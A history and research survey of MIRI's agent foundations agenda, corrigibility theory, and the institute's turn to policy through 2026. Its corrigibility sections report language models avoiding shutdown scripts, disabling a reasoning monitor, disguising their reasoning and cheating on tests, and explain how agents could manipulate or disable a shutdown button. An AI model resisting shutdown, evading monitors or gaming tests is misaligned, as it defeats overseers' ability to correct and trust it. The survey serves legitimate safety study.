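Adding rules by hand does not solve the problem either. In 2001 Bill Hibbard proposed training a simple program to recognise happiness in faces, voices and body language, and then building an intelligent system to produce as much of it as possible. Soares objected that the system would mostly make cheap animatronic figures that trigger the recogniser. If a rule requires the emotions to come from real people, the system can drug them. If another rule forbids drugs, the system can stimulate the pleasure centres of their brains. Each rule blocks one method, but the system is still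 maximising the wrong quantity. Hibbard later acknowledged the flaw.

Soares proposed that a system should learn values from labelled examples, as programs learn to recognise cats. But if a training set rates happy people highly and suffering people poorly, and contains no animatronics, its labels fit "happy people" and "human-shaped things that look happy" equally well, and the second may be the simpler rule. Ambiguity identification means getting the system to notice what its examples leave open and ask about it. But the examples leave almost everything open. Soares imagined a system that spends a week asking about wind patterns and another asking about elevation, and asks whether the people need brains only long after its programmers have lost interest. MIRI's second agenda, Taylor et al. (2016), made ambiguity identification the first of its eight topics.

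Researchers disagree about how often a trained system would learn the wrong rule. Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar assumed in 2023 that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that leads to the best behaviour in training. They constructed new situations in which most of these functions favour avoiding shutdown. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, rejects the assumption, arguing that both people and current AI models apply what they have learned to new cases. For example, someone who has never come across an unattended albino snake still knows not to steal it. This is a good objection to the assumption, but it has less force against Soares, who worried that the wrong rule might be simpler than the right one.

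A system that understood people could guess that they care more about brains than about breezes. Soares therefore also considered systems that model their operators and work out what they want. An early method of this kind is inverse reinforcement learning, which he traced to work by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell in 2000. The agent infers the reward function that another agent is trying to maximise. Existing versions defined that function over observations, which brings back the problem with the camera. Suppose an operator asks a system to take a friend into hiding. The system could abandon the friend somewhere dangerous, report that all is well and use the money it saved to benefit the operator. An operator who trusted the report would prefer these observations to the ones they would have had if the friend were safely hidden, but would be horrified if they knew what had happened.

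The system might also change its operators' wishes to make them easier to satisfy. Its makers cannot simply forbid it to influence the operators, because every question it asks them influences them.

Today's training from human feedback resembles Soares's proposal to learn from labelled examples, except that the labels describe answers rather than outcomes in the world. People compare or rate a model's answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and training favours answers with high predicted ratings. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, objects that this merges all norms into a single learned number, so nothing guarantees that obedience takes priority when it conflicts with the task. Hudson (2026), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, considers behavioural training largely successful so far, but notes that optimising for users' approval has made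 models sycophantic. Developers have been able to fix such mistakes because the models either accept changes or cannot resist them.

### Five requirements and a button

A more capable system might resist correction. For example, a system that values animatronic figures might predict that more training data would lower their rating and lead it to make fewer of them. That outcome is worse by its current ratings, so it would have a reason to remove the mechanism through which it learns.

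Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, looked for an agent that has no such reason in the first place. They studied the crudest form of correction, a shutdown button, and asked for a utility function with five properties:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to cause the press.
4. It builds new agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
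5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

They rejected two simple remedies. The first was to penalise deception, which would encourage the agent to look for forms of manipulation that the definition of deception misses. They compared such penalties to adding a refrigerating element to a toaster that burns bread. The second was to make the agent uncertain about its goal, which fails if the mistake is in how it resolves the uncertainty. An agent built to maximise people's inner satisfaction might study whether opiates or stimulants give them more of it, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them.

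Like the computer that calculates π, an ordinary maximiser would disable the shutdown button. If normal operation is worth 10 to the agent, shutdown is worth 2, and the chance of a press is one half, then leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 2 = 6. Disabling it, which lowers the payoff by 1, is worth 10 − 1 = 9. If shutdown were worth much more, say 15, the agent would instead have a reason to make people press the button, possibly by doing something harmful.

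Stuart Armstrong's technique of utility indifference adjusts the value of shutdown to match each action. Let *N* be the utility function for normal operation and *S* one that rewards shutting down. In the version that Soares and colleagues analysed, the agent's utility after a first action *a* is

*U* = *N* if nobody presses the button, and *S* + *f*(*a*) if someone does,

where *f*(*a*) = E[*N* | no press; *a*] − E[*S* | press; *a*].

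E stands for expected value. In the example, *f* = 10 − 2 = 8. Leaving the button alone is now worth 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × (2 + 8) = 10, and disabling it is still worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. After a press, the agent still chooses the action that scores highest under *S*, because *f* adds the same amount to the score of every action.

The compensation also removes any reason for the agent to keep the button working. Suppose that the agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and that making the machines stop after a press would lower its expected utility by 0.01. Without this feature, a press would cause a disaster with a utility of −1,000 under *S*. The compensation would then rise to 1,010, and the agent would expect 10 without the feature and 9.99 with it, so it would leave the feature out however bad the disaster.

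Soares and colleagues called the other failure "managing the news". If an agent gets 10 when a coin lands heads and nothing when it lands tails, watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could instead build an arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only after heads, so normal operation given no press is worth 10, and the compensation makes a press worth 10 too. The agent therefore builds the arm, even though the arm does not change the odds of the toss. An agent that could not reach its button might commit to doing damage after bad luck, so that people would press the button for it.

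Soares and colleagues thought better counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. The problem of the neglected button seemed harder to fix, because the compensation that causes it is central to the method.

### What later theorems prove and assume

In *The shutdown problem*, Thornley (2024) proved three theorems suggesting that the difficulty is general. The first, as Thorstad states it, is that an agent will try to prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will try to cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one. Most of the theorem's conditions are standard, such as having consistent preferences and planning ahead. The agent must also have no preference about tampering with the button for its own sake. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of how to interrupt AI agents, uses the theorems to describe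 a trade-off in which patience and the ability to discriminate between options make an agent useful but can also strengthen its incentive to manipulate the button.

Thorstad doubts that much about catastrophes follows from the theorem, because a request to shut down gives the agent information. An agent that cares what people want should conclude from an urgent request that carrying on may be disastrous. It may then prefer to stop, and may also dislike disobeying. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone does not show that an agent would ignore such a warning. But his agent already cares what people want, and Soares and colleagues wanted a method that would work even if the programmers had specified the agent's goal incorrectly.

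Thornley has proposed training agents to have preferences only between futures of the same length, so that they are indifferent to when they shut down. Thorstad objects that such agents can miss out on benefits. In his example, an agent can collect coins for two turns, or press a button to get three more turns. An agent of Thornley's kind picks between the two lengths at random, however many coins the extra turns would bring. The same indifference would make the agent safe if the button cancelled a shutdown.

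Nayebi proved that an agent maximising the discounted sum of a single reward cannot satisfy all five properties in every environment of a certain class. Nayebi instead gives the agent five separate scores: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Their weights are far enough apart that success at the task cannot compensate for acting without permission, lying or causing irreversible effects. In a one-round game, the best policy is always to wait for a person's approval, never lie and leave the switch alone. In a 2026 version of the paper, Nayebi calls the framework the first complete formal solution to corrigibility in this game.

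Asking permission before every action would be a heavy burden for software that takes thousands of steps. The 2025 version of the theorem for many rounds also applies only to agents that care very little about the future. Let γ be the present value of one unit of reward a round later. The theorem requires a safety margin, which is always smaller than the fourth weight, to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a sum that is more than four times that weight. This is possible only if γ is below 1/9. The theorem further assumes that the system has learned the scores accurately and that any agent it creates inherits them.

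Obedience does not guarantee good results either. Carey and Everitt, in *Human Control* (2023), say that an agent solves a shutdown problem only if its average utility to people is at least zero. Nayebi's proof that the five scores meet this condition assumes that an overseer switches the agent off whenever its action would be worse for people than shutdown.

Hudson keeps a single goal but changes how the agent values actions. The agent is first given the ability to refuse any correction without penalty. Each action is then scored at what it would have been worth under the original goal if the agent had refused, plus a small bonus for accepting. In the button example, leaving the button alone and refusing to shut down would be worth 10, and disabling it would be worth 9. The agent therefore does best by leaving the button alone and accepting shutdown, which scores 10 plus the bonus. Building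 the arm no longer helps, because the agent values that action as if it would keep running after the press, with the coin still showing tails. Soares and colleagues had suggested this kind of counterfactual reasoning.

Nayebi's impossibility result does not rule this out, because Hudson's agent considers only the reward for its current action, not the sum of rewards over time. That reward has to come from accurate predictions of long-term value. The method does not discourage the agent from blocking corrections when it can do so without reducing its reward. An extension deals with the fourth property by penalising actions that create uncorrectable agents, but it assumes that somebody has already identified those actions.

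### Tests on language models

Researchers can now test some of this on real systems. Thorstad discusses an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of mathematics problems. Partway through, each model was told that requesting the next problem would run a script to shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind found that the behaviour disappeared in three leading models when the instructions explained how to comply. Confusion about the instructions therefore explains much of the behaviour better than a drive for self-preservation. None of the tasks involved serious harm.

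Hudson's experiment gave three models a clearer reason to resist. The models had to write code for tests that they could pass only by cheating. They knew that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down before they could answer if it found a plan to cheat. When the prompt mentioned that they could disable the monitor, they did so in 73% of cases. Adding the transformed goal to the prompt reduced this to 1%, and reduced attempts to disguise their reasoning from 17% to 0.1%. The models still cheated 92% of the time, since the transformation changes only whether a model accepts correction. Hudson changed only the prompts, and no one has yet trained a language model on a transformed goal.

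## Soares as director, and MIRI's turn away from the agenda (2015 to 2026)

MIRI put the agenda together to prepare for a conference in San Juan, Puerto Rico, in January 2015. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, hosted the conference. Academics such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the leading AI textbook, met researchers from Google DeepMind and from the few organisations that studied long-term risk. The meeting led to an open letter, accompanied by a document on research priorities. Soares reported that this document cites the agenda extensively.

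Elon Musk then gave $10 million for research grants, and Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI risk, added $1.2 million. Soares (2015) told donors that summer that MIRI's researchers had received money from four of the grants.

### A new director and a five-year hope

Soares became MIRI's executive director on 1 June 2015, succeeding Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI since 2011 and left for a research post at the charity evaluator GiveWell. In *A fond farewell and a new Executive Director*, Muehlhauser wrote that the board had unanimously backed Soares, partly for his technical ability and how quickly he learned new skills.

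Ten days into the job, Soares answered questions on the Effective Altruism Forum. He expected to spend less time on mathematics and more engaging with academics outside MIRI, mostly by publishing papers and going to conferences. He hoped to see a "fully naturalized AIXI" within five years, meaning a theory of how to build a reliable agent that has unlimited computing power and, unlike Hutter's AIXI, is part of the world it reasons about. He called that timetable wildly optimistic and said that concrete progress on any one of the agenda's topics would thrill him.

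One questioner worried that MIRI's ideas might help somebody build dangerous AI. Soares accepted that a good theory of logical uncertainty would probably bring advanced AI closer. But he preferred ten years that ended with systems built on sound theory to twenty made up of "19 years of hacks and 1 year of patches". He saw only two routes to a good outcome. Either somebody would build an aligned system capable enough to keep dangerous ones from taking off, or the world would coordinate on a very large scale. He thought the first slightly more promising. He also listed ways the research could turn out not to matter, including that people would need the theory but not finish it in time.

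The agenda shaped how MIRI spent its money. The research team had three members in mid-2015, and MIRI looked for more through summer workshops on alignment problems and a fellowship programme. In its summer fundraiser, MIRI told donors that with $250,000 it could hire one to three more researchers, and that with $500,000 it could aim for a core team of ten and perhaps recruit specialists in type theory, a branch of logic useful for verifying programs that reason about themselves. With $6 million it would start a second team to take a different approach to alignment. The fundraiser raised $631,957 from 263 donors, more than any earlier MIRI fundraiser. By September 2016 MIRI had seven technical research staff, and its budget had grown from $950,000 in 2014 to about $1.75 million.

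### A second agenda for machine learning

In May 2016 MIRI announced that it would divide its research between the original agenda and a new one about machine learning, whose lead author was Jessica Taylor. Taylor and her coauthors assumed that advanced AI would arrive soon and that developers would understand its workings little better than they understood the neural networks of 2016. Their topics included how people could oversee a system more capable than themselves and how to keep a system from causing large side effects.

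Once MIRI had two agendas, it needed a name for the first, so it replaced "aligning superintelligence" in the title with "agent foundations". According to a MIRI employee, some people outside the institute also thought the new name described the work better. The employee later suggested that "agency foundations" would have been clearer still, since nobody should want the first very capable systems to be agents in every sense.

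### Open Philanthropy's review

In 2016 Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI about $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers. Few people were clearly qualified to judge MIRI's work, which often didn't fit into any academic field, so Open Philanthropy organised an unusually thorough review.

MIRI submitted five results from the previous 18 months, all on highly reliable agent design. Four dealt with logical uncertainty and one with systems that reason about themselves. Open Philanthropy had four technical advisers: Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei, who now runs the AI company Anthropic. Two of them and one or two of eight outside academics (seven professors and a graduate student) read each of the four papers. The remaining result, logical induction, existed only as a presentation, which Christiano and the programme officer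 Daniel Dewey reviewed. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda and its relevance to safety.

Most reviewers found the work technically non-trivial but unimpressive, except for Fallenstein and Kumar's software for a proof assistant that reasons about its own logic. Its outside reviewer thought few computer scientists could have produced it. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might achieve in one to three years. The advisers generally doubted that solving the agenda's problems was crucial. They agreed strongly that the work would be least useful if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years. Ten years later, the leading AI systems are built with deep learning.

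The comparison with a graduate student is based on a narrow sample. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff to learn what an additional researcher would contribute, and it avoided older papers on which Christiano might have collaborated. The reviewers therefore saw nothing on decision theory, corrigibility or value learning. Their verdict is better evidence about the value of expanding MIRI in 2016 than about the agenda as a whole.

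Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000. It credited MIRI with explaining the alignment problem early and expected it to draw more people into the field. It was unsure of its own judgement because the adviser who had thought about these questions longest, Christiano, tended to be the most optimistic. Besides its reservations about the mathematics, it believed that MIRI's undiplomatic way of communicating had made some mainstream researchers more dismissive of the problem.

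### What MIRI had predicted

Before the reviews began, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to forecast them. Soares (2016) published his probabilities in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The forecasts covered Fallenstein and Kumar's paper, two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues, and a draft by Vanessa Kosoy. Of the Garrabrant papers, *Inductive Coherence* was about assigning probabilities that respect logical relations between statements, and *Asymptotic Convergence* was about learning statistical patterns in the results of computations. Kosoy's *Optimal Predictors* proposed a definition of a good approximate answer to a problem too hard to solve exactly.

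| Paper | Forecast for outside reviewers (bad / meh / good) | Response |
|---|---|---|
| *Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL* | 25% / 65% / 10% | Technically impressive, but untested at scale |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% / 60% / 20% | Neither outside reviewer was much impressed |
| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 35% / 57% / 8% | One reviewer reported gaps in the main proof, another thought it added very little |
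| *Optimal Predictors* | 40% / 35% / 25% | Very mixed |

Soares was right about the general tone, though he gave the best-received paper only a one in ten chance of success. He conceded that the proof in *Asymptotic Convergence* was "a bit lax", and Taylor supplied the missing steps. He also agreed that neither of the two papers by Garrabrant and colleagues was compelling alone. They interested MIRI because the obvious methods for respecting logic conflicted with those for learning patterns, a problem that logical induction then resolved.

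MIRI had said that reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, their lukewarm response is weak evidence against the work, but donors also had little besides MIRI's own assessment to judge the work by.

Several reviewers doubted that the Löbian obstacle would ever affect a real machine, because real machines would rely on rules of thumb instead of proving theorems. Soares agreed that they would, but replied that a rule of thumb that approximates an unworkable method will probably not work well either. In his view, designers therefore need to know which kinds of reasoning about oneself are reliable.

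One adviser preferred research like the work on Q-learning, a popular way of training systems by reward. Q-learning systematically overestimates how good a situation is, and researchers had found a correction that improved real systems. Soares thought such work worthwhile but expected the machine-learning community to do it without MIRI. He traced the disagreement to his beliefs that aligning a very capable system is much harder without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and that basic research can change which kind of AI people build first. Later events weakened the case for the second belief, since developers kept scaling up neural networks and MIRI's theory did not divert them.

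### Dewey's ten per cent

In his own 2017 assessment, Dewey agreed that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfactory accounts of good reasoning, and that people should be very worried about a powerful system if nobody can explain why it would be aligned. He doubted whether highly reliable agent design would provide that explanation.

He knew of no case in which a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone find or fix a problem in one. AIXI and Solomonoff induction came closest to what MIRI wanted, and neither seemed to have been much use for real systems. He put the chance that MIRI's theory would apply to early advanced AI at roughly 25%. He also noticed that few AI researchers championed it, although some had taken up MIRI's ideas about corrigibility and specifying values. Given these doubts, he thought there was about a 20% chance that the theory, if it matured while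 people did little other alignment research, would significantly help them build aligned systems.

He then lowered this to 10%, because he expected more from training systems to reason as people do, or in ways that people approve of. Following Christiano, he argued that a rough grasp of human values would be enough for such a system to ask before doing anything drastic and to avoid manipulating anyone, and people could correct its remaining mistakes. If a deeper theory proved necessary, failures in earlier systems would probably reveal that.

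Dewey offered MIRI's decision theory as a counterexample to his own point about champions. He believed it was a significant advance in philosophy, though few professional philosophers had adopted it. He trusted it partly because a few philosophers who had studied it seriously thought well of it, and he had no comparable endorsements from AI researchers for the rest of MIRI's research. He considered a 10% chance high enough to keep the research going at its existing size, especially as few others would fund it, but he was ambivalent about funding more.

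Soares accepted most of Dewey's summary of MIRI's case. He compared the mistakes he feared to the choice by the designers of the programming language C, in the early 1970s, to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length at the start. The choice seemed minor but was still causing security flaws decades later. Soares did not think most mistakes would end in catastrophe. He thought a careful team would more likely fail to build advanced AI at all, or see that its system was misaligned and not know how to fix it.

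On precedents, he said that AIXI had little influence because it combined ideas the field already used, and he offered Shannon, Alan Turing and Thomas Bayes as better examples. Their work shows that basic theory can guide engineers, but none of them supplied what Dewey had asked for, a complete account of an agent that somebody then used to repair a real agent.

Later in 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, intending to cover about half its budget. Open Philanthropy explained that an outstanding machine-learning researcher with an interest in safety had reviewed logical induction very favourably. It had also made more grants in the field, so it worried less that a large grant would look like an endorsement. It was still sceptical because of most of its advisers' opinions, but it now had better grounds for thinking that the research had "a nontrivial chance of turning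 out to be extremely valuable". One critic of MIRI had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next assessment would be no more favourable. He lost, and the winner directed the money to MIRI.

The favourable review counts against the idea that outsiders needed long conversations to appreciate MIRI's work, although it was one person's opinion of MIRI's strongest result.

### The programme that "largely failed"

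By the time the larger grant arrived, MIRI had moved much of its effort elsewhere. Early in 2017 it began projects that involved far more engineering, and it kept most of the results private. Developers normally train neural networks by gradient descent, which adjusts millions of numbers in small steps to reduce a network's errors. This leaves nobody with a clear account of how the finished network works. Soares and Yudkowsky hoped to find another practical basis for AI, with reasoning that people could follow.

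In December 2020, in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy*, Soares wrote that this project had "largely failed", in the sense that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether to blame the execution, the difficulty of the problem or the underlying theory. They had been moving too slowly for the time they thought was left.

Soares was writing about the research that began in 2017, though people sometimes take his statement as MIRI's verdict on the 2014 agenda. A MIRI employee confirmed soon afterwards that work on agent foundations was continuing. In the same update, MIRI named two pieces of agent foundations research as its most interesting public work of the year. One was Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning for agents whose hypotheses may not include the truth. The other was Garrabrant's Cartesian frames, which describe an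 agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and its surroundings.

Secrecy makes it hard to learn from the failure. Abram Demski, a member of the agent foundations team, came to think that private research goes significantly more slowly because it lacks feedback, though some people at MIRI did not share this view. Money was not the obstacle, since MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, over four times its 2016 budget.

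### Policy comes first

For the next two years MIRI looked for a better plan. It kept supporting the agent foundations team but did not try to enlarge it. In October 2023 Malo Bourgon became chief executive and Soares became president. Bourgon said MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research, aiming for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people.

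He gave two reasons. First, MIRI had lost hope that anybody would solve alignment in time, partly because GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the models behind ChatGPT, were more impressive than some of its staff had expected. In a poll that autumn, most of its researchers estimated when human-level general AI would arrive, and the median was nine years. Second, the public and politicians had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. Soares had rated technical success slightly above global coordination in 2015, and MIRI now reversed that ranking. Bourgon still thought a policy effort was very unlikely to succeed, but every other plan he knew of looked worse.

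Soares and Yudkowsky had gone further, believing that people should not try to align superintelligent AI at their present level of intelligence. They wanted humanity to enhance human minds first and leave the problem to those smarter people.

Lisa Thiergart, who managed MIRI's research, dissented in a footnote to the announcement. She thought research was what MIRI did best in the medium to long term, and that its experience with agent foundations could help produce theoretical frameworks for safety standards. She also thought regulators and AI companies needed strong technical arguments more than philosophical ones addressed to the public. MIRI did set up a technical governance team to do research for regulation, which Stewart (2024) announced in *April 2024 Newsletter* alongside a growing communications staff.

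### The agent foundations team leaves

In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that Garrabrant, Demski and the rest of the agent foundations team would leave at the end of the month. Soares and Yudkowsky had sponsored the team from the start, but as AI advanced they increasingly doubted that such work would yield significant results soon enough. MIRI's leaders called the team's work "stellar", but decided against giving the team a different focus or making it an independent group with its own restricted funds under MIRI's legal umbrella.

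Soares had described this outcome in 2015, in which people need a theory but do not finish it in time. MIRI's judgement was about the speed of the research, and nobody there said that the agenda's questions were the wrong ones.

That made the decision puzzling to some LessWrong readers. One argued that a halt is useful because of what people do with the extra time, so an organisation that campaigns for a halt should want somebody working on the theory. Rob Bensinger of MIRI replied that the institute still sponsored some alignment research and was glad that agent foundations existed, but that its leaders had too little hope in this approach to keep paying for it. The reply explains MIRI's priorities but does not fully answer the objection, because the second arrangement that MIRI rejected would have let other donors pay.

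Another reader had drafted an open letter against the move, arguing that theorists should be ready in case AI systems became able to help with their research. After talking to the team, the reader decided that its members would be better off in an organisation that believed in their work, although no such organisation existed.

### MIRI and agent foundations in 2026

Soares is now best known for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), a book he wrote with Yudkowsky. They argue that companies grow modern AI systems through training instead of designing them, and cannot choose or reliably inspect the goals that result. They conclude that a superintelligent system made by anything like present methods would pursue aims nobody intended, and that everyone would die. The agenda described the same danger in 2014, but Soares now wants to stop people from building such systems instead of developing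 a theory of how to align them. His case still depends on the belief that people cannot align a very capable system without understanding how it reasons, a point on which he and Open Philanthropy's advisers disagreed in 2016.

The rest of MIRI works towards the same end. In November 2025 the MIRI Technical Governance Team published an example international agreement that would limit the scale of AI training and restrict some kinds of AI research. *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* (2025) reminded donors that their money had once paid for papers on alignment, but had more recently paid for the governance team and the book. In June 2026 MIRI (2026) launched AI StopWatch, a channel for news and analysis about AI. The governance team had six papers at an International Conference on Machine Learning workshop that summer, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026), and Soares appeared at a summit for chief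 executives. In October MIRI updated a memo that collects Chinese statements in favour of global AI governance.

The theorists have carried on with much less money. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month and asked readers for monthly donations. Several people inside and outside MIRI had advised him to keep doing what he was doing. His main subject is still close to Vingean reflection. He wants to find the conditions under which an agent that can rewrite itself will keep the properties that make it safe.

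Some former members of the team also sought funding through a new organisation, the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE), which received only small sums at first. Longterm Wiki's *General support of Algorithm Design* lists a 2025 grant of $79,000 from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

AFFINE held its first seminar in 2026, a month-long retreat for thirty participants, with Demski and Kosoy among the mentors. The organisers told participants not to aim for results. In *AFFINE a retrospective* (2026), they argue that AI systems are rapidly getting better at solving precisely stated problems, so progress on alignment will increasingly depend on people who can find the right problems to state. Demski, who uses Claude in his own research, reported that a version released in 2026 had passed a tipping point and let him keep making progress. When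 asked whether they would recommend the seminar, participants gave it an average of 9.1 out of 10, though this doesn't measure whether it advanced the theory.

The organisers plan a second seminar for January 2027. Manifund's *AFFINE event prep*, a funding request, also proposes a longer fellowship and, eventually, a hub to support several research organisations.
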